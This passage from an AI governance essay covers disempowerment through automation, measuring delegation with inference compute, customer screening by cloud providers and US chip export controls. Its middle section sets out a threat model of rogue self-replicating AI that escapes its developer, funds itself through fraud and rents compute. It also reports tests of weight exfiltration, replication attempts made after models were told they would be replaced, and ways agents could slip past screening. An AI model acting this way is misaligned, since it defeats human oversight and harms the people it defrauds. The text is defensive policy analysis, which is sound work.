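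Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mainly because these institutions can't function without people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Companies therefore need customers with wages, and governments need workers to tax. Even the worst governments in history relied on human labour, which left people some influence over them.

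If AI does the work more cheaply, that reliance ends. Strikes lose their force because AI can replace the strikers, and consumers who earn less have less say over what companies produce. People could try to protect themselves through politics, but companies that profit from automation could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it does.

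People might still live well on shares or a basic income while losing control over where the economy is heading. In a worse scenario, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities.

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument for these scenarios would fail if progress stalled while institutions still needed people. There is little sign of a stall so far, since the length of the software tasks that AI can complete is doubling every few months.

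A better reply is that adoption is slow. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of workers in jobs that AI could largely automate, such as bookkeeping. They used AI for three times as many of the tasks it could help with as people in less threatened jobs did, but still used only a fraction of its theoretical potential. The researchers add that AI could increase demand for some kinds of work. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion. Slow adoption might only postpone the problem, but that would still give governments time to respond.

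The main question is whether people have to be economically useful to keep their power. Pensioners are an obvious counterexample, since most don't work and politicians still compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that depend on other people's work. History can't settle the question, because every country so far has depended on people's work.

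### A change that training thresholds miss

Suppose a bank starts using an AI model to summarise loan applications in January, has it recommending decisions by June, and lets it make them by December. This involves no further training, so no training-compute threshold would detect the change. Ansari reviewed the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none imposes any duty tied to inference.

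The bank's inference compute would probably rise as it gave the model more kinds of work. If thousands of organisations did the same, the national total would rise too.

### From chips to hours of work

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* shows how to build such an indicator. Its figures are for OpenAI in the autumn of 2025, when GPT-5 was the company's leading model:

| Step | Estimate |
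|---|---|
| Chips available | 1.1 million H100-equivalents |
| Share used for inference | 44%, or about 480,000 |
| Operations per day, at 5–30% utilisation | About 10^25 |
| Operations per token | 1 × 10^11 to 6 × 10^11 |
| Tokens per day | 10 trillion to 100 trillion |
| Tokens equal to a person's eight-hour day | 240,000 to 8 million |
| "Digital workers" | 7 million (90% interval, 400,000 to 300 million) |

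Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. It is low for inference because chips spend much of their time moving data. Epoch AI checked its hardware estimate against a second one based on ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus an allowance for business customers, that gives about 20 trillion tokens a day. The two methods together gave a median of 19 trillion.

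Converting tokens into workers is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's output would equal that of about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on METR software tasks that take a person an hour. By that measure, the same output equals that of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated 7 million.

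This is the capacity for tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. To estimate the hours of human work replaced, a government would also need to know how much of the output was useful and whether a person would otherwise have done the work, because people ask chatbots for many things they would never have paid anyone to do.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) is a newer estimate that covers the whole industry. It starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production. It calculates how many chips the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 would allow, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip could run at once. The result is 33 million to 171 million agents using the best models, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Because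 an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, they could supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents, so the choice of model alone changes the result by a factor of 11 or more.

Capacity can also far exceed use. Li and Bye calculate that if just 20% of this compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Yet the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold annually. Prices could fall, or many of the agents could be idle. A government that used capacity to measure the work delegated to AI might overstate that work several times over.

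### Three growth rates for the same year

Growth should be easier to estimate than the level, since a constant error in the conversion would cancel out. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while raw compute grew 2.6 times. The larger figure uses an index that counts memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic speed, as Li explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Memory matters because a model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's weights and its stored data on the conversation so far.

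Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) had earlier put the growth of inference capacity at 3.4 times a year, for a fixed model and a fixed length of request. Over three years, that rate compounds to a 39-fold increase, compared with a 97-fold increase at 4.6 times a year.

The number of tokens that chips can generate depends heavily on the length of each request. Epoch AI estimates that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could have generated 20 billion tokens a second from the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is more typical of long agent tasks, the total would have fallen to 500 million tokens a second.

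The number of tokens served has been growing faster still, at about tenfold a year. So a government might conclude that AI activity had grown 2.6, 4.6 or 10 times, depending on which series it chose.

Tokens seem the closest of the three to actual work, but agents inflate the count. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens came from rereading text they had already processed.

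National totals are also hard to compare. China's daily volume passed 500 trillion tokens in June 2026, according to TechNode. That is about 5.8 billion a second, more than the 5 billion a second that Epoch AI cited for the whole world a month earlier. Growth could explain some of the difference, but the two counts probably also use different definitions.

### The compute needed for each task

Even a perfect measure of inference compute would leave a bigger problem. The number of tasks completed equals the compute used divided by the average compute per task, and that average can move a long way in either direction. If the compute in use grew 4.6 times, in line with capacity, the possibilities would include:

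| Compute per task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Halves | 9.2 times as many |
| Stays the same | 4.6 times as many |
| Doubles | 2.3 times as many |
| Rises fivefold | 0.92 times as many |

The first row would mean a very rapid handover of work to AI, while in the last row AI would be completing slightly fewer tasks than the year before, even though the compute series is identical in both.

Recent price data contain evidence for both directions. Epoch AI finds that, since 2023, the cost of a fixed level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year. But *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens, which has cancelled out the drop in price per token. Both findings can be true if buyers keep moving to models that use more tokens per task.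 Prices also reflect profit margins and cheaper hardware, so neither finding can be converted directly into compute.

Measuring hours of human work instead of tasks partly solves the problem because it accounts for Greenblatt's point that bigger jobs need more compute. When tasks need five times the compute, the hours of work done still grow 4.6 times if each task would take a person five times as long, but fall by 8% if the tasks are the same size and the model just reasons for longer.

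The amount of compute needed to do an hour of human work isn't constant. Greenblatt suspects that for some easily checked work, once a model is near its limits, eight times the compute might only double the length of task it can finish. Each hour of human work would then take four times as much compute. Toby Ord replied by pointing to METR's data on shorter tasks, where the achievable length seemed to grow as fast as the fifth power of compute. Greenblatt answered that METR's curves came from cutting agents off early, which makes the agents look worse at low compute budgets than they could be.

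A statistical agency could handle this roughly as it handles inflation. Each quarter, it would measure how much compute popular AI systems need for a fixed basket of jobs, such as reconciling a set of accounts, and use the result to convert total compute into hours of work. The choice of basket would matter a lot. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the price index moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. A similar error in the compute index could hide much of a year's growth in delegated work.

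### What compute can't show

Measuring compute reveals little or nothing about the most important aspects of delegation. When the bank's model went from recommending loans to granting them, it processed the same applications. Its compute use might even have fallen, since it no longer had to write explanations for a loan officer.

Some very consequential decisions also take very little compute. Suppose a country's banks delegated all 10 million of their yearly lending decisions to AI, using 10,000 tokens for each. That would take 100 billion tokens, which OpenAI's chips could have generated in about eight minutes in 2025. If AI-generated video became popular, it would add far more to the country's total inference compute.

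A total also can't show which institutions are using the AI. The best-known developers use a minority of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says the rest probably goes partly to smaller developers, open-weight models, robotics and recommendation systems. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it is debatable whether that compute should count as the developers' own. If a government collected reports only from developers, it could mistake customers switching from a developer's service to a partner's cloud for a fall in delegation.

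Compute also doesn't show whether people could take the work back. That depends on whether the bank still employs loan officers, whether they have practiced recently and whether its systems work without the model. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people stop learning skills they expect to be automated, some of this ability could disappear before AI use rises.

### Usage logs and surveys

Developers' logs contain details about tasks that chip counts can't capture. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 16.8% of work-related messages to ChatGPT concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. Among messages about tasks specific to some occupation, the share was 43.5%. But the logs don't show whether a shop owner who asks for marketing copy has stopped paying a marketer or never had one, and they usually don't show what the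 user does with the answer.

Companies also decide which logs to publish. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes Epoch AI's public tool for exploring ChatGPT use, built from metadata on millions of messages. Metadata is less invasive than the messages, but ChatGPT use isn't representative of AI use in general. Agents working inside a company's own software may matter more for delegation than chats.

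Researchers can ask workers about delegation directly. According to Epoch AI's August 2026 summary of a poll it ran with Ipsos, one in five of 1,106 employed American adults said that AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. This is a closer measure of how much work is delegated to AI than any measure of tokens, because it concerns work that a person used to do.

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about whether they use AI, and the polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use it at work. Both can track adoption over time, and the Census Bureau can compare industries. But a firm counts as a user whether one person drafts emails with a chatbot or AI chooses its suppliers. Employees may also not know about AI used elsewhere in the company, and those whom AI has replaced are no longer at the company to report that AI does their work.

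The three sources complement each other fairly well. Compute data covers agents that no employee sees, logs show what kinds of task people bring to AI, and surveys can establish who makes the final decision. If compute rose quickly while worker surveys showed little change, for example, a government would have reason to look for automation running in the background.

### Acting on the reading

Reporting duties are the easiest measure to justify. Cloud companies and developers already measure use for billing, and they could report their inference compute every quarter, broken down by the customer's industry and by whether a person or an agent made the request. Ansari warns that monitoring individual queries raises sharper privacy problems than monitoring training runs, but industry totals wouldn't require anyone to read a query. However, a bank often buys AI through a software supplier, so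 the cloud company might record the supplier's industry instead of the bank's, and no report would cover an organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

A tax on inference could slow the replacement of workers, but it would have to be very high. In Epoch AI's example from 2025, an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 if an engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. Doubling the AI's price would hardly affect an employer's choice. A tax that made the AI as expensive as the engineer would have to be between 400% and 9,900%.

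The tax would also make the government more dependent on revenue from AI, which is one way Kulveit and colleagues expect citizens to lose influence. Paying the money out as a dividend would protect people's incomes but leave that dependence in place. The tax might still be worthwhile for sharing the gains, though that is a different purpose from keeping people in charge.

A cap on total inference would limit the scale of automation more directly. It would need regular tightening as tasks came to need less compute. If the compute per task halved every year, a fixed cap would allow eight times as many tasks after three years. A cap would also cut the wrong uses first, because scarcity would raise the price of compute and it would go to whoever could pay most. The bank could easily afford its eight minutes' worth of tokens, while students and small charities might have to give up theirs. And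 if one country in a multipolar world imposed a cap alone, its companies could send their queries to data centres abroad, so the cap might not reduce how much work they delegate to AI.

Sector-specific rules fit the problem better because they can apply to the decision itself. A government could require a named official to make the final decision on a welfare claim or a prison sentence, with enough time to disagree with the AI. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of certain high-risk uses, including credit scoring. Such rules are hard to enforce if officials approve whatever the model recommends, so a regulator would have to check how often they overrule it, and perhaps insert deliberately bad recommendations to see whether officials notice.

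A government could also test whether delegation to AI is reversible. It might require a tax office or hospital to run an essential service without AI for one week a year, much as some organisations already rehearse for power cuts. If the backlog became unmanageable, the regulator could require the organisation to hire and train staff while experienced people were still there to teach them.

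## Screening cloud customers to deny compute to self-replicating AI

In rogue replication, AI agents copy themselves and obtain compute without any human's authorisation. Rules on how organisations such as banks or ministries use AI would not cover this, because no organisation would have chosen to use the agents. The agents would still need chips, and the simplest way to get them is to rent them from a cloud company. Know-your-customer rules would make that harder by requiring cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks must.

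### How AI could spread without permission

In 2024, METR described a threat in which a model escapes its developer's control, earns or steals money, and spends it on compute to run more copies that do the same. METR doubted that authorities could shut down such a population of copies, though it ranked the threat below some others.

A spreading agent is hard to stop because someone has to disable every copy, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. If authorities find and disable 990 of 1,000 copies, and the other ten double in number every month, there will be 1,000 again in less than seven months. The original developer may not be able to help. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn the Australian government that once agents operate on the open internet, the organisation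 that deployed them cannot apply many of the necessary controls.

A large population of self-replicating AIs is easier to find than a small one because it makes more payments and, if it is funded by fraud, leaves more victims. Police have trouble stopping online fraud, but a cloud company can refuse a suspicious customer.

Other threats may also deserve more concern. Extra copies of a model are dangerous only because of what they can do, and a model that can do serious harm could do it for a criminal or a hostile state without escaping. Some developers have also given replication lower priority. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

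### What the tests show

In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI divided replication into four areas: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the system that holds them, setting the model up on new machines, and staying there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models.

The models could rent machines from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves and take model weights from systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only 9 for the hardest versions of the tasks. Black and colleagues concluded that the models weren't yet a credible threat but might soon become one, especially with human help.

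The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has newer results on 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They did best at getting money and compute, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI groups passing identity checks with other tasks involved in getting resources, so these scores don't show how much of an obstacle the checks still are.

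An agent with a 60% chance of success at each separate task would complete an escape requiring four such tasks only 13% of the time. But if it could start again after every failure, it would have a 94% chance of escaping at least once in 20 attempts. Defenders therefore need to notice failed attempts and block the next ones. AISI's tasks are easier than those a real escape would involve.

Air and colleagues have shown that models can copy themselves to other machines without human help. OpenAI (2026) reported that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used several accounts belonging to other people, but it did not report any self-copying.

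It is less clear whether models would try to replicate on their own. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. Air and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models did try, but in situations researchers had arranged, for example after telling a model they would replace it.

### What a provider would do

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gives the most detailed procedure. The scheme is aimed mainly at companies training frontier models and buyers trying to evade export controls, but it would work in much the same way against rogue agents.

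Suppose a new company asks to rent 64 H100s. The provider asks for proof of incorporation, a registered address and the names of the directors, then checks them against government registries. It also identifies the "beneficial owners", the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it, and records their official identity numbers. This makes it harder to hide behind a shell company. Egan and Heim say in a footnote that providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities, so that an AI system can't acquire compute for itself.

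A provider would have to connect each account to a person who accepts responsibility for it. It can't simply refuse orders placed by software, because many real companies now use agents to manage their cloud accounts.

The next step is to set a threshold of compute use that triggers closer checks. Providers already record chip-hours for billing, so they can convert these records into a total number of operations. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

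The provider would then watch for changes. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to measure a customer's compute and distinguish training from inference, without reading any code or data. That distinction is useful for finding unreported training runs but does little against rogue agents, which would mostly run inference, like any chatbot business. Egan and Heim list more relevant warning signs, such as use that doesn't match the customer's stated purpose and unclear sources of funding, which an agent relying on stolen money would have particular trouble explaining.

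Most customers who show warning signs like these will be legitimate. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, ten of them fronts for rogue agents, and its software catches 90% of the fronts but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The software would flag nine fronts and about 1,000 legitimate customers. More than 99% of automatic suspensions would be mistakes, so a flag should normally lead to a request for more information.

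Providers also need to share information, because a customer could split its orders among several of them. Banks have dealt with similar evasion for decades. When the United States required them to report transactions above $10,000, some people broke large sums into smaller ones to avoid the reports, and Congress eventually made this a crime. Cloud companies could share reports of suspicious customers, though antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. A technique called private set intersection would let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

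The last step is to suspend service. Heim and colleagues want providers to be able to disable an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, and Egan and Heim want a regulator to be able to order a provider to stop serving a customer. The order of events would matter with a replicating agent. A sensible shut-off might go like this:

1. Cut the machines off from the network, so that the agent can't send out more copies.
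2. Save the contents of the machines as evidence, and revoke the passwords and keys stored on them.
3. Look for other accounts with the same owner, payment details or software.
4. Warn other providers, then stop the machines and lock any stored copies of the weights.

If several providers found copies of the AI, they would do best to shut them all down at the same moment, because the first shutdown could otherwise prompt the remaining copies to move to new machines. The providers would also need a quick appeal process and someone on duty to run it, since a mistaken shutdown could take a hospital's software offline.

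Unenforced rules wouldn't be enough to make providers do all this. American regulators didn't enforce bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim recommend substantial fines for deliberate violations and rewards for whistleblowers.

### The American rule that stalled

The US Commerce Department proposed something similar on 29 January 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). Cloud companies would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Akin, called this "a substantial new compliance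 regime".

More than a year later, in March 2025, the rule was still a proposal, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). It was meant to carry out two executive orders, a 2021 order on cyberattacks and the revoked 2023 order on AI.

Even if finalized, the rule would have covered only foreign customers, so a rogue self-replicating agent could have avoided its checks by using an American identity. Heim and colleagues recommend extending checks to domestic customers, but only those with frontier-scale workloads.

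### How many chips a rogue model needs

Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold around the compute used to train GPT-4, which they put at $50 million. They saw it as a major advantage that this would affect very few customers, but a threshold that high would also miss a small group of rogue agents.

One of the open-weight models that Air and colleagues tested runs on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, and another needs two H100s. A larger model with a terabyte of weights would need at least 13 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, just to hold the weights. The strongest closed systems may need more, but their developers keep the sizes secret, and engineers can often compress a model to fit on fewer chips.

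The table assumes rent of $2 per chip-hour and chips running at 40% of their top speed. The last column shows how long each customer would take to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, if the provider counted inference as well as training.

| What the customer runs | H100s | Rent per day | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a mid-sized open model | 2 | $96 | About 400 years |
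| One copy of a terabyte-sized model | 13 | $624 | About 60 years |
| 1,000 copies of the larger model | 13,000 | $624,000 | 22 days |

Real inference usually runs at lower utilisation, so these times are, if anything, too short. A threshold designed for frontier training would catch a large fleet in one account within weeks but would never catch a single copy. The same two chips can run many agents at once, so even the first row could represent a fair amount of automated labour.

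A threshold based on the number of chips would work better. If a customer had to pass full checks before renting eight H100s, an agent couldn't run a terabyte-sized model from one unchecked account. It could still run the mid-sized one. To cover that case, providers would need to do at least a basic identity check on everyone who rents an AI chip.

### Privacy and small customers

Checking every customer would remove much of the original proposals' appeal. Heim and colleagues play down the privacy problem partly because their scheme concerns a few large corporations, and data protection law is stricter about people than about companies. Checking every renter would mean collecting identity documents from students, hobbyists and researchers, which would give hackers a good reason to steal those documents. Heim and colleagues suggest that in many cases providers keep their records and hand them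 over only when the law requires it. That limits government surveillance but doesn't protect the records from theft.

The checks also cost money. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Compute providers have far fewer customers, so the total would be much lower, but the cost per customer could be high for a small host. If a full check cost $200, it would add about 40% to the bill of someone who rented one H100 for ten days, but almost nothing to a frontier developer's bill.

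Small providers made related objections to the 2024 proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the rule didn't coherently define the services it covered, gave too little guidance on what counted as an adequate check, and misjudged what providers know about their customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for an assessment of the costs to small businesses. It preferred programmes for detecting abuse of cloud services, expecting them to work better than identity checks.

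The Chamber is partly right about rogue replication. Monitoring for abuse might catch an agent that uses somebody else's account, which identity checks would miss. But monitoring can start only after the agent has access to chips, and it may not detect an agent that behaves like an ordinary business, so a provider needs both identity checks and monitoring.

Egan and Heim mention a compromise in which every customer gets a light check and only the largest get the full one. The light check might require a verified payment method and one identity document, and many providers could buy this checking as a service. An extra tier of checks starting at eight chips would work well against rogue replication, and most students would stay below it.

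### What gets past the checks

An AI agent can avoid customer screening by breaking into a computer that someone else is renting. That customer may have passed every check, and the provider sees only that a familiar customer's machines are busier than usual. Better security would help more here than stricter checks, and so would letting customers set spending limits that freeze an account when its bill suddenly jumps.

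Like any control that depends on cloud providers, customer screening also does not cover private hardware. Chip registries might help authorities find large private clusters, but not a pair of chips in an office.

A person might also rent chips for an agent in return for a share of its earnings, out of sympathy for it or without knowing that the client is an AI. This person would have a real name and passport, and possibly a real company. The identity check would still have some deterrent value, because investigators could question the person, which they can't usefully do with a fake identity.

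Finally, cloud companies operate in many countries, and some will have looser rules. Egan and Heim worry that strict American checks would push customers who want privacy towards those countries. They propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that don't meet them. The United States could also threaten to withhold chips. It already requires a licence for chips in foreign data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, under a November 2026 rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That rule concerns who the customer is and doesn't address whether the customer is human.

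### Making replication expensive

Screening can help despite these gaps, because a population of agents shrinks unless it replaces the copies it loses. If each copy sets up an average of 1.5 new ones before someone shuts it down, the population grows by half each generation. If screening blocks 40% of the new copies, the average falls to 0.9 and the population shrinks.

Screening could make self-replication unprofitable by raising the price an AI pays for compute. Suppose a copy running on two H100s earns $120 a day, mostly from scams, and pays $96 in rent. The $24 a day left over covers the first day's rent for another copy after four days. If screening forces the copy to use sellers who charge 50% more, its rent rises to $144 and it loses $24 a day. Nobody has measured how much such an agent would earn or how much screening would raise its costs. An agent that steals compute pays no rent,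 so screening works only if stolen machines are hard to keep.

Screening has its clearest advantage against large populations of self-replicating AI. A few copies could probably survive for years on stolen machines and in lax data centres. But a population running on two million H100s would need about 4% of the world's stock, which would cost $35 billion a year to rent. It could hardly get that many chips without dealing with large providers, which are best able to check their customers.

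Screening therefore matters most in a multipolar world, where open-weight models are widely available and the provider with the weakest checks might rent to anyone. It does almost nothing about gradual harm, since the institutions that hand their work to AI are legitimate customers. It could also fail in a fast takeover, because the AI might persuade people to rent compute for it, or already be running on 100,000 chips in its developer's data centre. Heim and colleagues would also apply providers' duties to companies that use their own hardware. This may be the most valuable part of their proposal for a fast takeover, because an AI that takes over its developer's chips does not need to rent compute.

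## Using chip controls to keep frontier developers few

Export controls go further than customer screening, because they may require a seller to refuse a law-abiding company headquartered in a restricted country.

The United States uses chip controls mainly to stay ahead of China. People who worry about an AI catastrophe have another reason to support them, since fewer frontier developers would mean fewer that could cause one. But the remaining developers would have more power over everyone else, and slowing a rival doesn't necessarily make the world safer.

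### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, rates each chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic has a TPP of about 16,000. The main controlled category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as weaker chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area.

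Anyone, including a foreign reseller, needs a licence to move a controlled chip to a restricted country or customer. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because their manufacture depends on American technology. BIS can approve an application, refuse it or attach conditions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first of these controls on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They applied only to powerful chips with very fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with slower connections, and sold it in China. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. The US government banned the H20 too in April 2025, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts, then allowed it again a few months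 later.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have set up a worldwide tiered system of chip licensing and controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework.

A year after the framework, BIS loosened the rules for China. A company can now ship at most half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to users in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen for unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). The US government still considers sales of the H200, a more powerful version of the H100, case by case, but Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has stopped selling it under these licences.

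### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could legally rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, this was legal because BIS said in a 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. The customer received only the results of a computation, while the hardware stayed where it was.

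The rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this exemption. It aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A supplier needs a licence for the chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster adds that the control also applies if a data centre later switches its chips to serving such customers.

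"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at a single data centre or across linked ones. This is equivalent to about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Renting 750 H100s for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $3.2 million. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would perform 2.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, about a quarter of the EU's threshold and 70% of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

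The limit is low enough to prevent a frontier training run at one site. But data centres count as linked only if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese developer might therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. It would struggle to train one large model on them, but it could run thousands of small experiments or generate synthetic data. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a requirement for "robust due diligence" on customers' ownership. This makes it harder to hide behind a shell company but doesn't stop anyone from splitting orders.

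The same rule requires licences for covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert chips from these countries. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. Data centres that already supply significant compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

### The bills in Congress

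Congress may soon go further. Three bills could become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal describes them as follows:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict remote access; give Congress 30 days to block other advanced-chip licences |
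| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allies 150 days to adopt matching rules |

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, said in July that all three were likely to enter the Senate's version. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed them. An earlier attempt, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. According to Lawfare, the Senate passed it, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

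On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signalled his support for the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and says leaders expected to release the final text within days. If the bills pass, the biggest change may be that a president could no longer reopen sales of the best chips just by rewriting the rules.

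### How far the controls have slowed China

China has only about a tenth of the AI compute sold since 2022, even counting smuggled chips. American companies spend much more on AI, so China would probably have less compute than the US even without the controls. Still, the controls clearly hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not a lack of money.

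Chip controls have set back Chinese models less than the gap in chips suggests. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead. At METR's latest rate of progress, the length of task AI can complete grows two- to fivefold in that time. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag also affects how capable a model anyone can download.

The new rule is only about two weeks old, so nobody can measure its effect yet. The best hint comes from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). According to unnamed sources, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. If Moonshot now releases a major model every six months, its newest one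 is three months old on average, and yearly releases would raise that to six months. The rule would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's lag, or more if having less compute kept each new model from catching up as far as before.

Developers can use distillation to get around the controls with hardly any chips. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to give much smaller models a good part of R1's reasoning ability. If a Chinese developer bought 10 billion tokens from an American model at an assumed $10 per million, it would pay $100,000 for data that reflects a training run costing hundreds of millions. American developers can try to close the accounts involved, but the buyers can use intermediaries.

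China also makes its own chips. Huawei's need much more power than Nvidia's for the same computing speed, but a country with plenty of electricity can tolerate that. China is limited more by how many good chips its factories can make, which is why the MATCH Act targets their machinery.

### Does a slower rival mean a safer world?

Suppose each frontier developer independently has a 2% chance per year of causing a global disaster. With n developers, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.98^n, which is about 6% for three developers and 45% for thirty.

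The calculation is useful mainly because its assumptions are so easy to question. Developers train similar models by similar methods, often copy each other's, and may all miss the same flaw. The odds will also vary from company to company. Changing either assumption can change the answer completely:

| Assumption | 3 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% each, independent | 6% | 45% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 4% | 27% |
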